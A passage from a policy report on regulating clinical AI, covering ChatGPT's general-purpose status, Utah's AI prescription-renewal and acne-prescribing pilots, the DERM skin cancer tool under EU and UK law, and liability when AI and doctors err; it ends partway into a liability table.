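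These suits could change ChatGPT more than any existing health regulation has. A court could order clearer warnings or restrict what OpenAI says in advertisements, and other chatbot companies would notice a large penalty. But the suits cover so many alleged harms, from suicide to cyberattacks, that medical accuracy may receive little attention. A judge could also find the advertising deceptive without deciding how often a chatbot may miss an asthma attack before it is too dangerous to sell.

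### Why it pays to stay general

Suppose a small company used the model behind ChatGPT to build an app that only told people with asthma whether to go to hospital. To sell the app, the company would have to say what it was for, and that claim would make the app a medical device. The company would probably need FDA authorisation and evidence of accuracy. ChatGPT can answer the same question for the same patient without either, because OpenAI sells it as a general-purpose product and disclaims this use. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Eases Wellness Device Regulation, But Marketing Is Still Key* (2026) describes a similar incentive for health trackers, many of which can avoid FDA review if they make no explicit medical claims.

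Intended use was a reasonable basis for regulation when a maker had to advertise a medical function to find customers for it. People now discover for themselves that a general-purpose model can interpret a blood test. As a result, the most capable systems can face less premarket review than much narrower products that would be easier to test.

OpenAI tests its models. It works with hundreds of doctors, and it reports that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, its own set of difficult health tasks. These results are useful evidence of progress, but OpenAI chose the tasks and decided what score was good enough for release. IDx, by contrast, had to meet targets it had discussed with the FDA.

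There are good reasons not to put a whole chatbot through the same process. Nobody could run a trial for every medical question. A model might also be obsolete before its review ended, since OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March, GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 by July. Delay would hurt people who get good advice from a chatbot and can't easily see a doctor.

These reasons are much less persuasive for a few dangerous situations. Doctors largely agree on which symptoms need an ambulance, and an outside laboratory could test each new model on several thousand emergency and suicide scenarios in days. Ramaswamy and colleagues want companies to demonstrate safety in emergencies through external testing before wide release. The FDA could try to require this under its existing powers, but it would first have to decide that OpenAI intends ChatGPT to perform triage.

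## Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

OpenAI stays outside most health regulation by denying that ChatGPT diagnoses or treats anyone. Doctronic, a start-up, could not rely on such a disclaimer because it wanted its software to renew prescriptions, which only licensed practitioners may do. So it asked Utah to suspend its licensing rules, and the state agreed.

### Regulatory mitigation agreements

A 2024 state law, SB 149, made the pilots possible. It created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within Utah's Department of Commerce and authorised it to sign regulatory mitigation agreements. These are contracts that suspend enforcement of named state rules for one company's supervised trial. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that normally enforces the rule must also sign. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. The first term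 can last up to 12 months, and the office can end an agreement at any time for any reason.

The main aim is to gather evidence on whether the state should change the rule for everyone. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance* describes two earlier agreements, one with ElizaChat for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers and one with Dentacor for help diagnosing dental conditions.

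Doctronic and the state signed their contract in October 2025, and the service was open to patients by early January. The text, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), contains two waivers. The division will not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI authorises a renewal under the contract. It also will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. All other laws still apply. Injured patients can sue, and Doctronic must obtain any permission that federal agencies require.

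### One refill

Suppose a patient takes lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor like the one in the first section's example, and has no refills left. The contract sets out what happens next:

1. The patient creates a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification service. Doctronic discloses that the patient is dealing with AI and explains how to complain to the state.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, and checks that the name on the label matches the patient's. If it can't, the process ends there.
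3. Doctronic looks up the patient in Surescripts, a national network that carries prescription records. If a newer prescription has a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.
4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests that the drug requires.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It must do the latter if the case is complex, the information conflicts or the drug may be causing harm. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point.
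6. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

This is a more thorough check than many patients get when a busy clinic renews a prescription. But a careful doctor would want to see the patient's latest potassium result, while the contract only requires the AI to ask whether the patient has had the test. The patient may have had it without hearing that the result was high.

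The state has recognised this problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether Doctronic should have to access the patient's existing health record, and compared this requirement with the information doctors normally have when they renew prescriptions. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, later listed better requirements for health records among the changes to the pilot.

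### The drug list, insurance and responsibility

The contract lists 192 drugs, although press reports give the total as 190 or 191. The drugs range from vitamin E and melatonin to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding. The AI may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that the pilot also excluded drugs for managing pain, but ibuprofen and naproxen are on the list.

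The office has since removed butalbital, a potentially addictive barbiturate found in some headache tablets, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones. Several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, so it is worrying that either drug was on the original list.

The contract requires Doctronic to protect the state from claims arising from the pilot, but it has no insurance clause. Doctronic bought malpractice insurance anyway, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The office now says that before enrolling a patient, every company in the programme must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself, though a start-up that insures itself could pay claims only up to the value of its assets.

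Every prescription also carries the name of a licensed doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says this guarantees accountability and describes the licensing standards for these doctors as "untouched". That description is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic contract, in which the division promises not to discipline doctors just for being the named prescriber. A patient could still sue the doctor for malpractice, but might struggle to prove that a doctor who never saw the case was careless, and would probably do better to sue the company.

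### Three phases of review

Under the contract, doctors review renewals later, and review a smaller share of them, as the pilot advances. In phase one, which covers the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Doctronic becomes autonomous in phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients. The AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and doctors review all of them afterwards, so patients can collect a drug before any doctor has looked at the case. In phase three, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

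The office later tightened the first step. Each group of drugs now advances separately, and only after 250 prescriptions in that group and the office's approval. If the groups are the nine classes in the contract's drug list, doctors will have to review 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of about 250. A group could still advance with hardly any reviews of its rarer drugs, because most of its 250 prescriptions could be for the most common ones.

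The contract also specifies what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score for moving to the next phase. The office uses its own judgement to decide whether Doctronic can move on.

Sampling in phase three would be a weak way to find rare errors. Suppose 5 of 1,000 renewals in a month are dangerous. A doctor who reviews a random 10% of the 1,000 has a 59% chance of seeing none of the five. Complaints from patients and pharmacists might reveal some of the dangerous renewals the doctor missed, but only after someone noticed a problem.

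Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in phase one in August 2026, with doctors approving each renewal. Early headlines suggesting that AI was already prescribing alone in Utah were wrong. The pilot's first term expired in October, and the office had said that any continuation would need a new decision.

### The first five months

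The state published the pilot's first results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. For every 100 requests, the results work out roughly as follows:

| AI's decision | Doctors' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, but a second approved | 4 |
| Renew | Neither doctor approved | 2 |
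| Pass to a doctor | Doctor agreed | 19 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor thought the AI was overly cautious | 9 |

The first reviewers therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. The higher figure of 97% counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that first reviewers who did not agree wanted more information, such as laboratory results. These cases were not necessarily dangerous, but in phase two the patient could receive the drug before anyone asked for that information.

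The results are encouraging but limited. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. The reviewers also judged each renewal from the information the AI had collected, so they might not have known about a symptom if the AI failed to ask about it.

According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Such agreement is a reasonable standard for routine refills, but a poor one for a system that might be better than its reviewers.

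Doctronic can also change the software between phases. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found some of its escalations too cautious. Nine of every 100 patients might then get their drugs faster, but the phase one results would no longer apply to the software in use. IDx, by contrast, had to lock its retinal software before its trial began.

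After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious incidents, and disagreements between the AI and doctors carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside security test found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office considered them unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the service benefited patients, because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases.

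### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board advises the state on licensing doctors, but it learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued in its letter that each refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may spend months or years on a drug that no longer suits them.

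The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that doctors were still approving every renewal, medical professionals had vetted the plan, and patients had to see a clinician at regular intervals. It also pointed out that the board's role was advisory and complained that board members had written the letter outside a public meeting.

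The board's objection to the process is strong. Its task is to protect the public, so the state should have shown it the plan before patients used the service. The board's clinical argument is weaker, because doctors often renew long-term prescriptions without a new assessment. But the state mostly defended phase one, and the board's concern applies much more to phases two and three, when nobody would check a renewal in advance.

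As a result of the dispute, the board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office and reviews new proposals. There are about 40 of these proposals, according to the state's slides.

### From refills to new prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more clinical pilots. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, as Doctronic and Legion Health already do. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI's list has about 148 drugs and that the company will start with the less risky ones. Expect Fitness will use AI to assess women with pelvic floor problems, such as incontinence after childbirth, and to draft exercise plans, which physical therapists will review during the first phase.

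Nolla Health's pilot goes furthest, because its AI diagnoses acne and chooses a drug for patients who may never have had a prescription for it. The patient photographs their face from five angles and answers questions about their health. The software scores the acne's severity and picks one of eight creams, gels or similar treatments. It may not prescribe pills. It must turn away or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

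The stages resemble Doctronic's, but the conditions are stricter. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), doctors review prescriptions before they are issued for the first 100 patients, and weekly after they are issued for the next 400. After that, they check at least 10% each month. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) adds that two doctors must review each prescription in the first stage. To advance, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy that rule out automatic prescribing. The pilot can continue after a severe adverse event, but Nolla must report the event within 24 hours and go back to having doctors review every prescription before it is issued.

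Acne is a sensible place to start. HealthDay lists redness, dryness and peeling as the most likely side effects. A dermatologist's visit typically costs $150 to $300, while Nolla's app costs about $5 a month plus the price of the drug. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The American Medical Association still objects to AI practising medicine alone, and its chief executive doubts that such systems can meet the standards expected of doctors.

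The company already hopes to expand. Its chief medical adviser told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that it might eventually treat patients from the age of 13 and was exploring birth control. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor who now sits on Utah's advisory group, had warned about this kind of growth in a commentary on Doctronic, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to TechTarget's summary, Mello was concerned that once people accept a system, its maker can change it significantly with less scrutiny than it received at first.

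### How much a clean record proves

When a pilot records no serious harm, the number of patients limits what that shows about safety. If a harm affects a fraction *p* of patients, the chance that *n* patients all escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat *p* as implausibly high once this chance falls below 5%, which happens when *p* exceeds approximately 3/*n*. This is known as the rule of three.

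If no serious events occur in 100 patients, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%. With none in 500 patients, it could be as high as about 0.6%. For Doctronic's first 250 patients, the limit would be 1.2%. A service with a 0.6% rate of serious harm would injure 6,000 people if a million used it.

Even these limits are too favorable to the AI. Doctors check the first 100 Nolla prescriptions before anyone uses them, so a clean record in that stage partly reflects the doctors' work. The AI acts first only with the next 400 patients, and a clean record among them gives a limit of 0.75%.

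The requirement to miss no hard stops is an even weaker test, because only patients with one of the listed conditions count towards it. If 10 of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the AI catches all 10, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. (This figure comes from the full formula, because the rule of three is inaccurate for such small numbers.) Nolla could get a much better estimate by running thousands of invented cases through the software, including many patients who are pregnant or have severe acne. Its medical adviser says the company tested more than 10,000 cases before launch, and the state should publish how many of them contained a hard stop and how many of those the software missed.

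Evidence from outside the pilot also counts. Doctors have prescribed these acne treatments for decades, so nobody needs Nolla's 500 patients to learn whether the drugs themselves are safe. This argument is much weaker for blood thinners, because a safe renewal depends on the patient's current kidney function, bleeding history and other drugs, and the AI might get these wrong.

### Can a state let software prescribe?

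Utah can decline to enforce its own rules but cannot waive federal law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that, technically, federal law does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires an order from a practitioner "licensed by law", and Utah has not licensed Doctronic's software, only promised not to punish the company for lacking a licence.

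Utah says a doctor is legally the prescriber. According to its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a licensed doctor approves every refill, either directly or through the protocol that doctors set for the AI. This has some precedent, since doctors sign standing orders that let nurses and pharmacists vaccinate people the doctors never meet. But a trained and licensed person decides whether a standing order fits the patient, while software makes that decision in the later phases of Utah's pilots. The argument is even weaker for Nolla, because no doctor has ever prescribed the drug for the patient.

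The second federal issue is whether the software is a medical device. Nolla's almost certainly is, because it analyses images to diagnose a disease and selects a treatment. Doctronic's software is also intended for use in treating disease. As long as doctors approve every renewal, the company could argue that the exemption for clinical decision support applies, but the argument fails once the AI sends prescriptions to pharmacies by itself. Doctronic would then need FDA authorisation, unless the agency chose not to enforce the requirement.

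The FDA has shown little interest in enforcing federal device law against Utah's pilots. In January 2026 it declined to comment on the Doctronic pilot and called the matter outside its purview, Becker's Hospital Review reported, citing Politico. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press. The FDA is right that states regulate medical practice, but that does not explain why software that makes treatment decisions would not be a device. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the agency, told Politico that it might defer to Utah, as federal authorities have deferred to states on medical marijuana, or might later demand compliance. The companies therefore depend on both Utah and the FDA continuing to hold back.

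Congress could settle the question by passing the Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025. The bill would count an AI system as a practitioner that can prescribe a drug under federal law if a state statute authorised the system to prescribe that drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or otherwise authorised the system.

The bill would remove the main federal obstacle to AI prescribing, but it would also require more than Utah does now. Doctronic and Nolla would need FDA authorisation and would have to supply whatever evidence the agency required. They might also need a new Utah law, because a temporary promise not to enforce the licensing rules is arguably not an authorisation to prescribe. The bill does not specify how a state should decide which systems to allow to prescribe. Proposals to license AI as a practitioner are meant to address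 that question.

China's 2022 rules for online medical care, by contrast, require the treating doctor to write each prescription personally and forbid the use of AI to generate prescriptions automatically. These rules are much clearer than Utah's arrangement, and they protect patients from errors by unsupervised AI. But they apply to acne cream as strictly as to blood thinners, and they prevent regulators from running supervised trials that could show where AI prescribing is safe.

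## A skin cancer tool under European and British rules

Utah's pilots depend on officials choosing not to enforce the law. DERM, a program that assesses suspicious moles and other skin lesions, has a firmer legal basis because its maker, the London company Skin Analytics, took it through the ordinary process under Europe's medical device law. The company's February 2025 announcement, *DERM makes medical history as world’s first autonomous skin cancer detection system*, says that DERM can now clear patients of suspected skin cancer without a doctor checking its work.

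Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has a strong reason to want such a tool. NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which technologies to use, puts dermatology referrals at 1.2 million a year in its guidance *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those turn out to be cancer.

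### How DERM clears a patient

1. A family doctor refers the patient urgently. A trained member of staff photographs the lesion with a smartphone, usually through a magnifying lens called a dermoscope.
2. DERM checks that the picture shows skin and is neither too dark nor too blurred.
3. A fixed algorithm assigns the lesion to one of seven categories. Three are cancers: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma. Three more are abnormal or precancerous growths, and the last is benign. If a lesion has features of several categories, DERM reports the most serious.
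4. If the result is benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice on what changes to watch for. Otherwise a dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what to do.

This is autonomous clinical AI in the full sense, unlike IDx-DR, whose results a doctor still has to act on.

Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use* (2026) excludes children, lesions on the palms or soles, lesions under the nails, and lesions obscured by hair or tattoos. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible. DERM doesn't use information about the patient's age or changes in the lesion, even if staff have recorded both, and it doesn't check for some rare cancers.

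### Rule 11 and the notified body

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. Rule 11 covers software. If a program provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, its class depends on the harm those decisions could do:

- Class III if they could cause death or an irreversible decline in health;
- Class IIb if they could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery;
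- Class IIa in other cases.

Software that monitors the body is classified separately. All remaining software is Class I, and its makers generally declare their own compliance. DERM is in Class III because a melanoma it wrongly clears could spread before anyone checks it again.

Other skin cancer tools have received lower classes. Industrial News' *DermaSensor secures CE mark for detection device* reports Class IIb for a handheld device that helps clinicians decide whom to refer. NICE's *Regulatory information* lists three products in Class I, two of them under the directive that preceded the 2017 regulation, and DERM itself in Class IIa under British rules in 2022. Rule 11 doesn't mention clinician review of the output, and a missed melanoma is just as deadly with or without it. The most likely explanation for DermaSensor's lower class is that its maker and reviewer counted the clinician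 as a safeguard.

A notified body, not a government agency, approves a device like DERM before sale. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that a national authority has designated to check devices. For a Class III product, the notified body audits the maker's quality system, examines the full technical file and assesses the clinical evaluation, in which the maker gathers and analyses all the clinical data on the device's safety and performance in its intended use. Class III devices normally need a clinical investigation in patients. The certificate lasts up to five years, and the notified body audits the maker at least once a year and must approve significant changes.

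After sale, the maker has to keep collecting performance data, update its safety report every year and report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. These duties are stronger than those on many American devices cleared through 510(k). But the maker chooses and pays its notified body, which gives that body a commercial reason to be lenient.

### How accurate is DERM?

Two of the company's studies compared DERM with dermatologists. NICE gives these results for detecting any skin cancer:

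| Study | DERM's sensitivity | Dermatologists' sensitivity | DERM's specificity | Dermatologists' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-003 (dermatologists saw patients in person) | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |
| DERM-005 (dermatologists saw images) | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |

DERM-005 included only 67 confirmed cancers, so the gap in sensitivity amounts to two cancers. Neither study formally tested whether DERM was equivalent to the doctors. NICE's committee concluded that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive, which is fair but does not show that it is as good. DERM-003 also treated one dermatologist's opinion as the correct answer for lesions that were not biopsied.

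Data from routine NHS use look better, with a sensitivity of 97% for all skin cancers and 95% for melanoma. They cover 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 were assessed in hospital services with a recent version of DERM and had a final outcome the company could use. Outcomes are hard to confirm for any tool that sends people home. Doctors rarely biopsy a lesion that DERM has cleared, so a missed cancer may not enter the figures until the patient comes back.

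The melanoma estimates vary more than the headline suggests. A pooled analysis of three studies, using one phone and lens combination, put sensitivity at 87.2%. For the current version, DERM v5, Skin Analytics reports 96.9% for melanoma and 98.1% for all skin cancers, but cites "data held on file" rather than a published study. DERM v5 correctly identifies about 78% of benign lesions with a dermoscope image, but 51% with ordinary photographs alone. The company is now moving towards simpler equipment. HospiMedica's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care* (2026) describes DERM Zero, a Class III product for standard smartphones in settings such as pharmacies.

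When the company announced its certificate, it claimed 99.8% accuracy in ruling out cancer, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists. The figure appears to be the share of cleared patients who do not have cancer, which is bound to be high when cancer is uncommon. A program that cleared every urgent referral would be right about 94% of the time.

### The NHS's own conditions

A certificate allows Skin Analytics to sell DERM but doesn't oblige a hospital to buy it. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recounts that NICE's committee first recommended more research, then settled on a "use and learn" approach. Since May 2025 NHS services have been able to use DERM for three years while the company gathers evidence, under several conditions:

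- The company must confirm every year that it is collecting the evidence, and NICE can withdraw the guidance if it isn't.
- A health care professional must review the result for anyone with black or brown skin.
- Services must monitor DERM's accuracy and add further safeguards, such as wider professional review, where necessary.

NHS England also recommends informed consent. It suggests that hospitals start with a human "second read" of DERM's results and switch to autonomous use once they have "local confidence", but it sets no figure for that confidence. NICE reviewed its guidance in March 2026 and kept the recommendations.

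The condition on skin colour responds to a gap in the evidence. None of the participants in DERM-003 had black skin, and only 1% of those in DERM-005 did. The company's later data showed no missed cancers in people with brown or black skin, but the numbers were small. Even if DERM had caught all of 30 cancers in that group, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. The European label addresses this gap with an instruction to be cautious, which is hard to follow when no clinician reviews the result.

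### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of rules. An AI medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it, which in practice means Class IIa and above. Rule 11 therefore does double duty, and a maker that gets its software into Class I avoids both the notified body and, in most cases, the Act's high-risk duties. The most important of those duties for DERM are these:

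- **Data.** The data for training and testing must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom hospitals will use the system, and the maker must look for biases. Skin Analytics would have to address skin colour in its training data as well as on its label.
- **Logging.** The system must record events automatically, which would help investigators find out which version of DERM cleared a patient, and on what image. But the Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months, and a missed melanoma may take longer than that to come to light.
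- **Human oversight.** The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and the hospital must assign that job to someone with the competence and authority to do it.
- **Accuracy.** The system must perform at an appropriate level throughout its life, and the instructions must state its accuracy. The Act sets no minimum figure.

DERM is a specialised image program, but Skin Analytics could add a general-purpose language model to interview patients about their moles. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of such models to keep technical documentation and to tell companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft or tampering.

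An American device maker may get no such information. Even with it, Skin Analytics would have to prove that the whole device was safe. The model's developer would have no duty to make the model medically accurate, or to keep an old version available because a medical device relies on it.

The model duties also apply whether or not the developer claims a medical purpose, so OpenAI can't avoid them with a disclaimer about diagnosis. According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, the EU's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, a description that fits ChatGPT. The EU can therefore regulate general health chatbots to some extent without first proving they are medical devices, but these rules don't limit how often the chatbots miss an asthma attack.

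### What the EU has adopted and what it has only proposed

DERM doesn't have to meet the high-risk duties yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It delays the duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. DERM is software on its own, but it belongs in the second group because it is a medical device. The duties for that group were originally due to begin in August 2027. A device already on sale when the duties begin will have to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

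Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies lacked the technical standards and guidelines they needed to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. This could make it easier to study errors by skin colour.

Another adopted change, described in CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*, allows the European Commission to limit the Act's requirements where the law for a particular sector, such as medical devices, already contains similar AI requirements. This mechanism is now law, but the duties stay in place until the Commission uses it.

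The Omnibus did not amend the Medical Device Regulation, but the Commission separately proposed doing so in December 2025. The proposal, which has not been adopted, would take medical devices out of the group of products to which the high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission could later write AI requirements into device law. The proposal would also revise Rule 11 so that some software falls into a lower class.

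### One layer of rules or two

Critics of the two-layer system argue that a notified body already checks DERM's risk management, clinical evidence and cybersecurity, so a second set of rules on the same subjects mainly adds paperwork. Delay also harms patients. In 2023/24, about 120,000 people on the NHS's urgent skin cancer pathway waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis or an all-clear.

The Act limits the duplication by letting a maker combine the two sets of documents and have one notified body assess both. The shortage of finished standards was a better argument for delay, because reviewers can't apply "sufficiently representative" consistently until someone defines it for skin lesions.

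Defenders of the Act reply that device law was written for older products and barely covers training data, logs or the suppliers of general-purpose models. DERM gives them some support, since it obtained the highest class of certificate with evidence mostly from people with lighter skin. But the Act might not have changed much. Fewer than 0.5% of British skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups, so a developer required to look for bias would have hardly any data to use. NICE provided the practical protection by requiring a human review for the affected patients.

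A single review under device law, with the Act's rules on data and logging added to that law, would probably be better than two parallel regimes. But if the EU removes the Act's duties from medical devices before it adds equivalents to device law, makers will be bound by neither set of duties in the meantime.

### Overseeing a tool that replaces the reader

The Act's oversight duty is hard to apply to DERM, which saves time only if nobody reads the images it clears. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. If this required a doctor to confirm each discharge, autonomous use would be unlawful in Europe.

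The text doesn't explicitly require a person to review every case. It requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Only certain systems that identify people from biometric data need two people to verify each result, which suggests that the drafters deliberately chose not to require case-by-case review in medicine. A hospital could therefore argue that it oversees DERM by choosing which patients are eligible, monitoring results and switching the system off if results get worse. That argument is harder to reconcile with the requirement that a person be able to override the output "in any particular situation", because nobody can override a discharge that nobody has seen. European data protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, although explicit consent can permit them.

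NICE's figures can be used to estimate the effect of a second read. The table assumes that 6% of eligible patients have cancer, that DERM alone has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 42%, and that a second read raises sensitivity to 98%. At two NHS trusts, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM recommended.

| Per 1,000 eligible patients | DERM alone | DERM with a second read |
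|---|---|---|
| Cancers sent to a dermatologist | 57 | 59 |
| Cancers cleared by mistake | 3 | 1 |
| People without cancer cleared | 395 | 200–240 |
| People without cancer sent on | 545 | 700–740 |

The second read would find about two more cancers and keep 160 to 200 more people on the urgent pathway, but this estimate is rough because its inputs come from different studies and older versions of DERM. Skin Analytics charges £17 per review, so checking the 400 or so cleared patients would cost about £6,800. That is cheap for finding two cancers, but the NHS is short of dermatologists, and the extra appointments would use up much of the time that DERM was meant to save. If v5's sensitivity really is 98.1%, there would also be far fewer missed cancers for reviewers to find.

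Monitoring the whole service is the realistic alternative, but it has to catch rare errors. Checking a small random sample of cleared patients would miss most of them, as it would with Doctronic's refills in Utah. Matching cleared patients against later cancer diagnoses would find far more, though more slowly. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) lists the national cancer registry as a possible data source. A regulator could require this matching as a condition of autonomous use.

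The person in charge also needs control over decisions. Skin Analytics' instructions make a "Pathway Responsible Owner" at the hospital responsible for deciding how to manage patients based on DERM's output. In autonomous use, this person makes no decision about individual patients, so they are responsible without being able to exercise judgement. Skin Analytics also disclaims financial responsibility in the instructions for damage from using DERM, whereas IDx-DR's maker agreed to cover its software's errors. The EU's new Product Liability Directive prevents companies from using such terms against injured patients.

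### Britain's plans

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its device rules date from 2002, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces them. In 2024 the MHRA opened the AI Airlock, a programme in which developers work with it to test products that the existing rules handle badly. Taking part does not give developers permission to sell their products. One of the first participants, Newton's Tree, makes software that monitors the performance of other AI products. Its chief executive says in MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) that performance can change once a system is in routine use.

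Findings from the Airlock fed into the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in September 2025 to advise on new rules. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that 73% of those who answered its call for evidence thought the current framework insufficient to ensure safety and performance. The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. They include:

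- staged authorisation, in which a new model works under close supervision before the MHRA allows wider use;
- monitoring of performance throughout a product's life, and a way for the MHRA to authorise planned changes in advance;
- a public service for looking up safety information about a particular AI device;
- closer scrutiny of some products that makers now place in Class I themselves;
- contracts that divide responsibility between makers and health care providers, and fines for makers that break the rules.

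None of this is law. The government and the MHRA promised a formal response when the report came out.

The recommendation on Class I would close a gap, illustrated by DERM's rivals, that lets a company face less scrutiny by putting its own product in a lower risk class. The Commission's position on human oversight is harder to apply. Its deputy chair says patients want AI that "supports rather than replaces clinicians", but DERM replaces a clinician for the people it clears. Patients may accept that in return for a faster answer. In interviews that NICE considered, 21 people who had been offered DERM were very satisfied with the service, especially its speed, although some found a professional's review an important reassurance.

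Staged authorisation suits a product like DERM, which can start with a second read and later operate without one. This approach will protect patients only if the MHRA sets a pass mark for each stage, such as a maximum rate of missed melanomas among a stated number of cleared patients. Nolla's acne software in Utah has to agree with doctors 95% of the time before it can advance, while an NHS hospital can move DERM to autonomous use when its staff feel confident.

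## Who is liable when an AI and a doctor get it wrong

Rules that judges developed for human error still mostly determine whether an injured patient in the United States can win a lawsuit, and against whom. A disclaimer like the one in DERM's instructions doesn't settle either question.

Suppose a 60-year-old woman who has never smoked has a chest scan after a fall. An AI program marks a 9 mm nodule in her lung as suspicious and recommends another scan in three months. The radiologist thinks it is an old scar, overrides the program and reports nothing of concern. Fourteen months later the patient learns that the nodule was cancer and has spread.

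She has a strong case against the radiologist. Widely used guidelines call for further tests on a nodule of that size, so an expert witness can testify that a competent radiologist would have ordered them, with or without the AI. She must also prove that the delay harmed her, which is easier if prompt surgery would probably have cured her.

In the reverse case, the radiologist suspects cancer but defers to the program, which rates the nodule as harmless. The patient has much the same claim as before, because a competent radiologist would have ordered the tests regardless of the program's rating.

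### Why standard care is the safe choice

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) works through eight scenarios of this kind. They differ in whether the AI recommended standard care, whether its recommendation was right, and whether the doctor followed it. In four of them, the patient is unharmed and has no claim. The table applies the other four to the lung nodule. For a 4 mm nodule in a low-risk patient, the guidelines call for no routine follow-up.

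| Nodule | AI's advice | Doctor's response | Standard care? | Doctor probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
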